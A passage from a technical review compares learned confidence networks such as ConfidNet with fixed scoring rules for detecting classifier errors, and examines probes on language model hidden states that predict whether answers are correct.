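Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − t)), with a maximum of 1. With λ at 1, the best confidence in the earlier example is 1 for the cat, 0.77 for the dog and 0.56 for the horse. The cheapest strategy is thus to report a rescaled true class probability, the quantity that ConfidNet learned directly a year later. (In practice λ changes during training, and the network has to estimate t from the image's features.)

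DeVries and Taylor present this as a way to learn confidence without labels for it. It still needs the correct class labels, because every hint is the correct answer. Once the classifier got every training image right, there were no errors left to learn from, and the network began to give low confidence to easy images. DeVries and Taylor therefore made the images harder by cropping, flipping and partly masking them.

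ConfidNet uses only one layer, but earlier layers might also contain signs of a mistake. In *Confidence Scoring Using Whitebox Meta-models with Linear Classifier Probes*, Chen, Navrátil and colleagues (2018) attached a probe to each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier and trained it to identify the object from that layer alone. They then trained a "meta-model", on 10,000 images that the classifier had not used, to predict from all the probes' outputs whether the classifier's final answer was right. For comparison, they trained the same kind of meta-model on the classifier's final output alone.

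| Score | AUROC, correct training labels | AUROC, 30 per cent of training labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Meta-model on the final output | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Meta-model on all layers | 0.91 | 0.88 |

Unlike the ConfidNet experiments, the comparison isolates what the inner layers contribute. The inner layers contributed nothing when the labels were correct. With noisy labels, the meta-model that used all layers gained 0.14 over the maximum class probability, and more than half of that gain required the inner layers. Label noise probably damaged the classifier's final probabilities more than its earlier features, so those features still held information the meta-model could use.

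*Does VGGT Know What It Does Not Know?* (2026) reports a similar result for VGGT, a network for 3D vision, tested on difficult pairs of images. VGGT's own confidence separates easy pairs from hard ones. The network fails on 64 per cent of pairs in the least confident quarter and 6 per cent in the most confident. But within each quarter, its confidence is close to chance at ranking the failures, and a probe on its internal features does clearly better.

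In *TCPα*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) applied the ConfidNet design to a classifier that identifies rāgas, the melodic frameworks of Indian classical music, from 30-second clips. They kept the encoder frozen and did not copy it, so the confidence network always reads the classifier's own features. The classifier made about one error for every eight correct answers. A confidence network trained on the true class probability in the standard way scored only 25.4 in AUPR-Error, compared with 50.6 for the maximum class probability.

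They made two changes. One was to put a fixed share of errors, about 20 in every 64 clips, into each training step. The other was a new target that is always 1 for a right answer. For a wrong answer, it divides the true class probability t by the maximum class probability m plus t plus a constant α:

t / (m + t + α)

When the answer is wrong, m is larger than t, so this target is always below 1/2 and never overlaps with the targets for right answers. With α at 0, the target for the dog in the earlier example is 0.35/0.90, or 0.39. The new target alone raised the score to 74.3, the balanced training alone raised it to 83.1, and the two together raised it to 96.0, with an AUROC of 99.5. If this result holds on other datasets, a classifier's hidden state can contain nearly everything needed to detect its errors, even when its output probabilities do not.

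The result did not carry over to a second collection of recordings, because what the confidence network had learned about the classifier's mistakes was specific to the first. On the second collection its AUROC fell to 62.6, compared with 80.6 for the maximum class probability, which is not trained on errors. Fine-tuning on 5 per cent of the new collection's labelled training clips brought the confidence network's AUROC back up to 98.2.

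## Learned confidence networks against fixed scoring rules

The maximum class probability beat a confidence network on the second collection of rāga recordings, after the network had learned the classifier's errors on the first. Fixed scoring rules, of which the maximum class probability is the simplest, are formulas that turn a classifier's outputs or features into a confidence score without training on the classifier's errors. Engineers have proposed many more elaborate rules, but independent benchmarks have mostly found that neither these nor trained networks reliably beat the maximum class probability.

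The fixed scoring rules in this section are calculated without the correct answer, whereas statisticians use "scoring rule" for a way to grade a forecast once the answer is known. One example is the Brier score, which is a proper scoring rule. It adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If a classifier gives 0.67 to "3", 0.24 to "8" and 0.09 to "5", the Brier score is about 0.18 if the digit is a 3 and about 1.02 if it is an 8.

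### Six rules and three images

Imagine a classifier with four hidden units that chooses between "3", "8" and "5". Its output layer copies the first three units as the output scores s(1), s(2) and s(3), which engineers call logits, and ignores the fourth unit. Three images produce these hidden states:

- Image A: (2, 1, 0, 0)
- Image B: (5, 4, 3, 0)
- Image C: (2, 1, 0, 3)

The classifier answers "3" every time. Four of the common rules use only its outputs:

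- The maximum class probability is the largest p(k) after softmax.
- Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are: H = −[p(1) log p(1) + p(2) log p(2) + p(3) log p(3)].
- The maximum logit is the largest s(k) before softmax.
- Energy combines all the logits: E = −log(e^s(1) + e^s(2) + e^s(3)).

The other two use the hidden state. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far h is from the average hidden state m of the nearest class, in units of the normal variation σ. If the hidden units vary independently, its square is

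d² = [(h(1) − m(1))/σ(1)]² + … + [(h(4) − m(4))/σ(4)]²

The Trust Score compares the hidden state with those of individual training images. It divides the distance to the nearest image outside the predicted class by the distance to the nearest image inside it.

Suppose the class averages are (4, 0, 0, 0) for "3", (0, 4, 0, 0) for "8" and (0, 0, 4, 0) for "5", and every unit has a standard deviation of 1. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the Trust Score uses these averages as its only training images.

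| Rule | Image A | Image B | Image C | Confidence is higher when the value is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | higher |
| Entropy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | lower |
| Maximum logit | 2 | 5 | 2 | higher |
| Energy | −2.4 | −5.4 | −2.4 | lower |
| Mahalanobis distance, squared | 5 | 26 | 14 | lower |
| Trust Score | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.25 | higher |

Image B's logits are image A's with 3 added to each. Softmax cancels a constant added to every logit, so the first two rules give both images the same value. The maximum logit and energy rank B as the most certain of the three images, but both distance rules rank it as the least certain because its hidden state is far from every class average. Image C differs from A only in the fourth unit, which the output layer ignores, so only the distance rules separate them. If that unit normally varied with a standard deviation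 of 3, its contribution to C's squared distance would fall from 9 to 1, and C would look almost normal.

Entropy and the maximum class probability agree here, but they can differ. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 have an entropy of 0.67, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 have the same maximum but an entropy of 0.95. With only two classes, the two measures always rank images in the same order.

### What training on errors adds

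All six values are functions of the hidden state h, because the output layer computes the logits from h with fixed weights, and the class averages and stored training images are constants. A large enough second-order network g could therefore represent any of these rules.

Unlike the fixed rules, g learns its computation from the classifier's right and wrong answers. The Mahalanobis distance uses labelled training images to find the class averages, but not whether the classifier got a particular image wrong. Training could teach g whether images like B, with large logits and an odd hidden state, tend to be mistakes. No formula chosen in advance can determine that, because the answer depends on the classifier. g can also use the ignored fourth unit, which the first four rules cannot, but the distance rules can use it too.

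As with ConfidNet, training on errors cannot help if the classifier's probabilities already match how often each digit occurs among images with the same hidden state. The maximum class probability is then the chance that the answer is right, so no function of the hidden state can rank the answers better.

In that case, ConfidNet's best output is the sum of the squared probabilities, which can rank answers slightly worse than the maximum class probability does. DOCTOR, a fixed rule that Federica Granese and colleagues proposed in 2021, ranks answers by the same sum. On three networks in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, DOCTOR scored slightly below the maximum class probability, for example with an AUROC of 0.8514 against 0.8537.

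The boundary between fixed and learned is one of degree. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a number T before softmax, and an engineer chooses T so that the probabilities fit a set of labelled images. That is training, but of one number. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, write that such rescaling does not affect how well a score detects errors. With two classes this is exactly right, but with three or more the ranking can change:

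| Logits | Maximum class probability, T = 1 | Maximum class probability, T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, −6 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The change seems to matter little in practice. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports that temperature scaling on CIFAR-100 made a classifier's probabilities much more accurate but did not help it choose which answers to withhold.

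Logistic regression takes a further step towards a learned network. Kimin Lee and colleagues, who introduced the Mahalanobis score for neural networks in 2018, used it to combine the distances from several layers. Their labels marked whether an input was normal or abnormal, but the method works equally well with labels of right and wrong. With the maximum class probability m and a distance d as inputs, the confidence is

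c = 1 / (1 + e^−(am − bd + k))

where training sets a, b and k. Each ingredient is a fixed rule, yet the whole takes in the classifier's internal activity and learns from its mistakes, so it is a second-order network with three adjustable numbers. ConfidNet differs from it mainly in having many more.

### Medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine methods of scoring a classifier's confidence, to find which one a hospital should use to decide when a doctor must check the classifier's answer. The methods included the maximum class probability, DOCTOR, the Trust Score, ConfidNet and ensembles, which average several separately trained classifiers. They used six sets of medical images, including tissue slides, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound scans and photographs of the retina. They trained most of the classifiers five times from different starting points, and every method used the same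 architecture and the same kind of dropout, which switches off random units during training. Otherwise a method could look better just because its classifier made errors that were easier to find.

No method consistently beat the maximum class probability. An AUROC above 0.75 was achievable on every dataset, so the scores did detect errors, but they still missed many at a false alarm rate of 20 per cent. Ensembles were more accurate but not consistently better at detecting errors. The Trust Score did well on some datasets but badly on kidney cells and chest X-rays, where the hidden states of different classes overlapped, so the nearest training image was a poor guide to the correct class.

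Bernhardt and colleagues trained ConfidNet without fine-tuning the encoder, so they tested the version that reads the classifier's own features. In Corbière's experiments, that version had gained less than the one with a copied encoder.

### Corruptions, unfamiliar subclasses and new classes

A larger benchmark tested what happens when images change after training. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, compared twelve scores on convolutional networks and nine on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They used six collections of images and four kinds of test:

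- new images of the same kind as the training images
- the same kinds of image with blur, noise or other corruptions, at five levels of severity
- familiar classes in unfamiliar forms, such as breeds missing from the training set or tissue slides from another hospital
- classes that the classifier had never been taught, where every answer is wrong

Their main measure was AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. To compute it, one accepts only the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on, calculates the error rate among the accepted answers each time, and averages these rates. In the six-answer example from the first section, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and 1/3, so the average is 0.186. Jaeger and colleagues multiply AURC by 1,000, so they would report this as 186.

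Unlike AUROC, AURC also rewards a classifier for making fewer errors. Jaeger and colleagues chose it because some methods alter the classifier. A method that caused extra mistakes but flagged them easily could get a high AUROC and still leave its user worse off.

The table compares ConfidNet with the maximum class probability on convolutional networks. The rank is ConfidNet's place among the twelve scores by AURC.

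| Test | AURC, maximum class probability | AURC, ConfidNet | ConfidNet's rank | AUROC, maximum class probability | AUROC, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | 62.3 | 143 | 12 | 89.1 | 70.8 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 5.04 | 3 | 89.2 | 95.6 |
| Tissue slides, another hospital | 143 | 132 | 1 | 71.2 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 6 | 87.4 | 88.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 4 | 93.7 | 94.2 |
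| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 93.0 | 88.8 | 7 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
| House-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 photographs | 55.1 | 55.4 | 11 | 97.5 | 97.4 |

Jaeger and colleagues concluded that none of the prevalent methods outperforms a softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures. ConfidNet's results support this, since it came first on one test and last on another. But the conclusion depends partly on the measure used. By AUROC alone, ConfidNet came first in seven of the twelve tests that did not involve new classes.

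On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet ranked errors better than the maximum class probability but had a worse AURC, because its classifier was less accurate (73.3 per cent against 75.1). ConfidNet does not change the classifier's answers, so it did not cause the extra errors. Jaeger and colleagues had decided separately for each method whether to train the classifier with dropout, and the setting chosen for ConfidNet had lower accuracy. The entropy rule, whose classifier was also 73.3 per cent accurate, had an AURC of 77.0, worse than ConfidNet's 72.7.

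"Softmax baseline" also refers to two different methods. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet beat the ordinary maximum class probability. The baseline that beat ConfidNet averaged the probabilities from 50 runs of the classifier with dropout switched on, and had an AURC of 5.23.

The failure on wildlife photographs is harder to explain. ConfidNet went through those training images only five times before fine-tuning, compared with 200 times for CIFAR-10, so it may have been undertrained. But it went through the tissue slides only three times, and it did best there.

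Rounding had made the simple rule look worse than it is. At the usual 32-bit precision, a computer can round the probability of a very confident answer to exactly 1, so many answers tie and can no longer be ranked. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the maximum class probability had an AUROC of 85.9 at 32-bit precision and 94.9 at 64-bit. Rounding alone could therefore make a new method seem nine points better than the baseline.

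### Newer benchmarks and vision transformers

Jaeger and colleagues did not test ConfidNet on the vision transformer. Later benchmarks compare the fixed rules more fully and add some evidence on learned ones.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* compared 22 scores on a convolutional network and a fine-tuned vision transformer, and grouped scores whose results did not differ significantly. For detecting errors on ordinary test images, rules based on the output probabilities led on both networks. On the convolutional network, trained confidence outputs, including ConfidNet's, were also in the leading groups, but they had no clear advantage over the fixed rules.

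For images from outside the training classes, the best methods depended on the network and on how much the images differed from the training images. On the convolutional network, energy and the maximum logit did best when the difference was fairly small, and rules based on the geometry of the features did better as it grew. On the vision transformer, rules that measure how badly a few main directions reconstruct the hidden state were usually among the best.

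*A Canary in the Neural Mine* used much larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It compared 19 existing scores with a new one, CANARY, on corrupted images, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. The table gives AUROC averaged over 77 tests for each network. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, and the other two are convolutional networks.

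| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum class probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Maximum logit | 0.8016 | 0.8083 | 0.7854 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Trust Score | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

The Mahalanobis distance did worse than chance on the transformer because wrong answers tended to be closer to a class average than right ones. A rule designed to find unusual images can fail badly at finding wrong answers, since a wrong answer may come from an image that looks typical of another class.

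CANARY improves on the maximum class probability by combining it with a distance. To compute the distance, it removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most and compares what remains with correctly classified training images of the predicted class. A single weight, chosen by how well the combination detects errors on validation images, balances the two. By its main measure, CANARY matched or improved on the maximum class probability in 382 of 385 tests. The gain was largest on EfficientNet-B4 (0.0088), where the maximum class probability was weakest, and was 0.0008 on the transformer.

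At the end of 2026, the maximum class probability is still the baseline to beat for detecting ordinary errors, on both transformers and convolutional networks. Some methods improve on it slightly but reliably, and the best of them learns only one number from errors. The ImageNet comparison did not include ConfidNet, so we don't yet know how well a full confidence network would do on such large transformers.

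### Why the learned networks gain so little

The shortage of errors described in the last section is worse for large classifiers. *Learning to Predict Trustworthiness with Steep Slope Loss* (2021) trained confidence networks on ImageNet with three standard objectives, including ConfidNet's. With all three, the networks overfitted to the many correct answers and gave high confidence to wrong ones. Yet correcting the imbalance does not always help much. *Improving the Reliability for Confidence Estimation* (2022) trained a network on the true class probability with a method aimed at the imbalance alone, and reached an AUPR-Error of 50.3 on CIFAR-10, compared with 49.9 for ConfidNet. Balancing had more than tripled the same measure for the rāga classifier, so a shortage of errors can matter much more in some tasks than in others.

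A second reason is that the classifier has already used most of the information in its features. Training pushes the output layer to extract whatever separates one class from another, and that same information indicates how clear-cut an answer is. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* shows this overlap in a test of distance measures. Measuring distance from the predicted class instead of from all the training images raised AUROC by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when it was combined with the maximum class probability.

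This overlap is not inevitable. At any given hidden state, a small change alters the maximum class probability only if it has a component along one particular direction. In the vision transformer, the features could therefore change slightly along 767 of 768 directions without affecting the score. But those changes are useful only if they are related to errors, and most apparently are not.

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found the same kind of redundancy in a method that does not read hidden features. They rotated, blurred or otherwise slightly changed each image and checked whether the answer stayed the same. In 201 evaluations, this check was worse than the maximum class probability at detecting errors on clean images in every family of networks, and it used several times as much computation.

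They also proved why a changed answer adds so little. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits and Δ the list of changes in all the logits. If the answer changes, then

γ ≤ √2 × (length of Δ)

With a gap of 1, for instance, the change must have a length of at least 0.71. Answers with a small gap therefore flip easily, but the gap was already visible in the original output. Among images with similar gaps, the size of the change predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, barely above chance.

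Kalita and Singh found an exception with images deliberately altered to fool the classifier, where the output itself is misleading and extra evidence is most useful. The stability of the classifier's answer separated altered images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.37 for the maximum class probability.

A learned network could in principle exploit such cases, but only if it had trained on similar ones. ConfidNet trains on images from the same source as the classifier's, so it learns which features accompany errors there. When the data shifts, those features may no longer indicate errors in the same way. For a new class, ConfidNet's training target doesn't exist, because the classifier assigns that class no probability.

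*ViLU* (2025) suggests that some confidence networks have also lacked an important input, a representation of the class that the first model chose. It judges models that classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. A network that read only the image features did not beat a fixed rule on ImageNet. Adding the chosen class raised the AUROC by about 10 points. This makes sense because a container ship may be easy to recognise as a ship even when the model wrongly answers "ocean liner", so the second network needs information about the answer as well as the image.

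### Does a weak judge still have metacognition?

ConfidNet beats a softmax formula on tissue slides but not on wildlife photographs. Weak performance alone is no reason to deny that a confidence network has metacognition. People who misjudge their own answers are still judging them, just as a person with a poor memory still remembers things. Human confidence can also shift while accuracy stays the same, as in the positive evidence bias.

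Comparing a second-order network with a formula also measures something different from what the human studies measure. On Fleming and Lau's preferred measure, a score of 1 means that the confidence judgement lost none of the evidence behind the decision. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, the maximum class probability already uses all the evidence in the hidden state, so a second-order network that equals it is doing as well as possible. Psychologists would call that excellent metacognitive efficiency, meaning sensitivity relative to performance on the task itself, even though the second network uses extra computing power without improving on the formula.

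By the same standard, ConfidNet did poorly on wildlife photographs. The classifier's output was enough for an AUROC of 89.1. ConfidNet started from the features behind that output but failed to use much of the evidence in them, and reached only 70.8.

The formula does undermine the inference from good performance to metacognition. If softmax gives the same AUROC without a second network, that AUROC cannot show that a second network has learned about its classifier's weaknesses. Counting softmax confidence as metacognition too would mean that almost every image classifier has it, a consequence that Kanai and Fujisawa objected to. The case for the learned network would be stronger if it caught errors that the classifier's output didn't reveal, as the rāga network did on its first collection of recordings. Even that network needed externally supplied correct answers to learn about its classifier's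 mistakes.

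## Probes that predict a language model's errors

A correctness probe is a second-order network that takes a language model's hidden state as input and predicts whether the model's answer to a question is, or will be, right. Most are much simpler than ConfidNet, often with just one layer of weights. As with the image networks, a high AUROC does not show whether a probe has learned about this particular model or only about which questions are hard.

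### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state of up to several thousand numbers for each token, so whoever builds a probe has to choose which layer and token it reads. The probe is a small classifier. Like g in the first section, it learns from hidden states labelled right or wrong, but here the states come from a frozen language model answering questions.

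Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used about the simplest classifier possible. They asked six open language models questions such as "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" and recorded the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model had written any of its answer. They then averaged the hidden states for the questions that the model got right, did the same for those it got wrong, and took the difference as a direction:

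w = m(right) − m(wrong)

A new hidden state h gets a score according to how far it lies along this direction from the midpoint m of the two averages:

score = (h − m) · w / |w|

Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 2) for right answers and (1, 6) for wrong ones. Then w is (3, −4), which has a length of 5, and the midpoint is (2.5, 4). If the Hungerford question produces the hidden state (3, 3), subtracting the midpoint gives (0.5, −1). The score is (0.5 × 3 + (−1) × (−4))/5, or 1.1, so the probe predicts a right answer. A hidden state of (2, 5) would score −1.1, so the probe would predict a wrong answer.

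About 160 labelled questions were enough to find a usable direction, and 2,560 worked as well as 48,540. Scores from early layers predicted little, and performance levelled off about halfway through the network.

The idea goes back to 2022, when Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Hadas Orgad and colleagues (2024), found that a model can encode the right answer internally while writing a wrong one, according to *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026).

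### Probing a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out long working before giving a final answer, and often try again after reaching an initial one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split this working wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash, another language model, extracted the answer from each attempt and compared it with the correct one. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the end of each attempt.

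Most of the probes' AUROCs were above 0.7 across six models and four sets of maths and logic problems. One probe exceeded 0.9 on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The method worked much worse on a model that had not learned to write long chains of reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted the result before the model had finished an attempt. For an 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH problem set, the probe was 79 per cent accurate at the end of an attempt and 14 points lower a tenth of the way through. About 77 per cent of the attempts were right, so always predicting "right" would be almost as accurate as the probe at the end of an attempt. The probe's AUROC of 0.84 is better evidence that it separates right attempts from wrong ones.

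*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports an even higher AUROC, 0.95, for the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on 200 maths problems. A probe using only the internal states from the first step of the working reached 0.79, while a classifier using the text of that step reached 0.59. When asked to rate its confidence out of 5, the model gave its wrong answers an average of 4.55, only slightly less than the 4.87 it gave its right ones.

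Two results give reason to doubt the 0.95. On a smaller set of 89 problems, the probe for the same model scored 0.80. Oddly, a 72-billion-parameter model also reportedly got 33 per cent of the training problems right, while the 3-billion one got 53 per cent. Some answers may therefore have been labelled "wrong" for something other than bad reasoning, such as running out of space.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that 60.6 per cent of one model's answers to school maths problems counted as correct when it was limited to 224 tokens. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2 per cent of its readable answers were correct. A probe trained on labels from the 224-token run could therefore do well by detecting unfinished answers.

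### Could the question alone explain it?

A model that is good at science and weak at history will get more history questions wrong, so a probe can predict many errors from the topic. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) call this a question-side shortcut in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. A question's format can be another, since guessing gets half of all two-choice questions right but almost no open ones. Seo and colleagues also criticise a test of self-knowledge that asks models to recognise unanswerable questions such as "Do you like to go to the mountains?" The correct label is the same for every model, whatever it knows, so the test measures reading comprehension.

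Seo and colleagues estimate self-awareness as the probe's total performance minus the performance that information about the question alone would give. They conclude that existing methods rely heavily on shortcuts. Their subtraction is strict because it attributes any information available from both the question and the model's state to the question.

Cencerrado and colleagues compared the probe more directly with a judge that never had access to the language model, the network k of the first section. The judge took a numerical summary of the question's text, produced by a separate OpenAI model, and learned from the same labels of right and wrong answers as the probe. On TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions, the judge beat the probe for five of the six language models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the judge's AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.80 for the probe.

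Probes trained on different models also give largely similar estimates of difficulty. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes on four models to predict how long one of them would reason about a maths problem. The four probes ranked problems almost identically, with correlations of at least 0.926. A probe can therefore detect difficulty without detecting anything specific to the model it reads.

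One way to control for a question's difficulty is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question, since a probe that used only the question would score both the same. Kirin did this on logic puzzles with Ouro, a small language model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The probe read only the first 48 tokens of working, from attempts that had not yet stated an answer. Across all questions, it had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a score based on the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

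On a second set of 1,164 questions, the token probabilities plus simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the hidden states, so question difficulty may explain much of the first result. But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong answer to the same question, the probe gave the right one the higher score in 74 per cent of 73 pairs. That is better than chance, but with so few pairs the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the mid-80s. A language model that Kirin trained to judge the same 48 tokens as text did about as well as the probe. Much of the information was therefore in the text, and access to the hidden states gave the probe no clear advantage.

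A test by Yuan and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They generated 12 answers to each problem and used their probe to choose one. The chosen answer was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right for 88 per cent of problems. If the probe could tell right from wrong answers to the same problem with an AUROC near 0.95, it should have chosen far better. Its high AUROC therefore probably comes mostly from separating easy problems from hard ones.

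### Whether a model's own states have an advantage

Philosophers use the term privileged access for the special access people are supposed to have to their own minds. Ashuach and colleagues tested Llama for something similar. They trained several probes to predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, one using Llama's hidden states and the others using the hidden states of different models given the same question. All the probes learned from Llama's right and wrong answers. If Llama's states contain private information about its own correctness, the first probe should be more accurate than the others.

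On full test sets it mostly did not. But the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths questions, so Gemma's states may have predicted Llama's success because they predicted Gemma's own. To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues also tested the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

The table gives the AUROC of a model's own probe minus the AUROC of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. TriviaQA and HotpotQA contain factual questions.

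| Model | TriviaQA, all questions | TriviaQA, models disagree | HotpotQA, models disagree | MATH, models disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | +0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | +0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | +0.015 | −0.009 |

There was a small advantage on factual questions when the models disagreed, but none in maths. Ashuach and colleagues think this is because remembering a fact depends on what a particular model has memorised, while the difficulty of a maths problem depends on its structure. The advantage was absent in the early layers and grew with depth, which fits their view that it comes from the model's memory.

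The reported advantage of about 5 per cent is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. Calculated from the published figures, the AUROCs of the models' own probes on the disputed TriviaQA questions were only about 0.49 to 0.57, or about 0.53 to 0.61 at the best layers. A model's own states therefore predicted its errors better than other models' states did, but still poorly.

The disputed questions also put the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If Gemma's states indicate whether Gemma will be right, they also help predict Llama's success on most questions, but that prediction is wrong on every question where the two models disagree. Part of the gap may therefore come from the other model's probe doing worse. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless at least one model's states carry information specific to that model.

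Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, reached a more sceptical conclusion by fine-tuning whole language models to judge answers, rather than fitting probes to hidden states. When the judges had only the question, Llama3-70B predicted its own success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 77.6 per cent accuracy, and Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama's success with 78.2 per cent. When the judges also had Llama's answer, Qwen judged it more accurately than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

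The near tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama answered 78.3 per cent of MMLU questions correctly, so a judge that always predicted success would score about the same as either model. Two judges that had learned almost nothing would tie even if one had privileged access.

A better argument for the sceptical side is that Xiao and colleagues improved their predictions by training one judge on the records of eight different models. With the answers available, this shared judge had an AUROC of 0.890 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.865 for Gemma3-27B, compared with 0.857 and 0.811 for judges trained on each of those models alone. If predicting errors depended mostly on facts specific to each model, other models' records should have helped much less.

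Cheang Seng Chi and colleagues, whose work Ashuach and colleagues discuss, found that when a model retrieves the wrong fact and answers with it, its hidden states look the same as when it retrieves the right one. A probe may therefore detect that the model has recalled something without detecting whether it is true.

### Carrying a probe to new subjects

Cencerrado and colleagues trained their probes on TriviaQA and then applied them unchanged to other kinds of question. The table compares three of their six models with the judge that had only the question's text. GSM8K is a set of school maths word problems.

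| Model and method | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, question-only judge | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, probe | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, question-only judge | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, probe | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
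| Qwen 2.5 7B, question-only judge | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, probe | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

Across all six models, excluding GSM8K, the probe beat the question-only judge in 23 of 24 tests on new subjects. The judge had apparently learned which trivia topics a model was weak on, which helped little with questions about cities or arithmetic. The probe's direction must reflect something more general.

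The information the probes detect may not be private to the model. On the birth-year questions, one model's highest-scoring correct answers were about Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, so the direction may partly measure how famous a person is. Another language model's hidden states could contain much the same information. Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probes with a summary of the text, while Ashuach and colleagues compared models on the kind of question the probes had trained on. Testing another model's hidden states on new subjects would combine the two approaches and be a stronger test than either.

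Almost nothing predicted success on GSM8K from the question. The problem is not that maths leaves no trace, because the probes of Zhang and colleagues, which trained on maths and read the working, reached 0.82 on GSM8K with an 8-billion-parameter model. Their probes also carried over in part from one kind of reasoning to another:

| Probe trained on | AUROC on GSM8K | AUROC on MATH | AUROC on logic puzzles |
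|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The probe trained on logic puzzles still ranked maths answers fairly well, but its probabilities became unreliable. On MATH, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate was 0.19, compared with 0.03 for the probe trained on that dataset. An engineer using a confidence cut-off would need to set it separately for each subject.

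Orgad and colleagues had already found that probes transfer between similar tasks but fail between different ones. According to *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026), they concluded that language models encode several kinds of truthfulness. Ishraq and colleagues used difficulty to predict whether a model's correct answer would survive changes to the problem, including an added premise that contradicted the rest, and found that the relationship can even reverse between datasets. Correct answers to easier problems were more likely to survive in one set of competition problems (AUROC 0.88 on 34 cases), but less likely to survive in MATH problems (AUROC 0.35).

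### Does the language model use the information?

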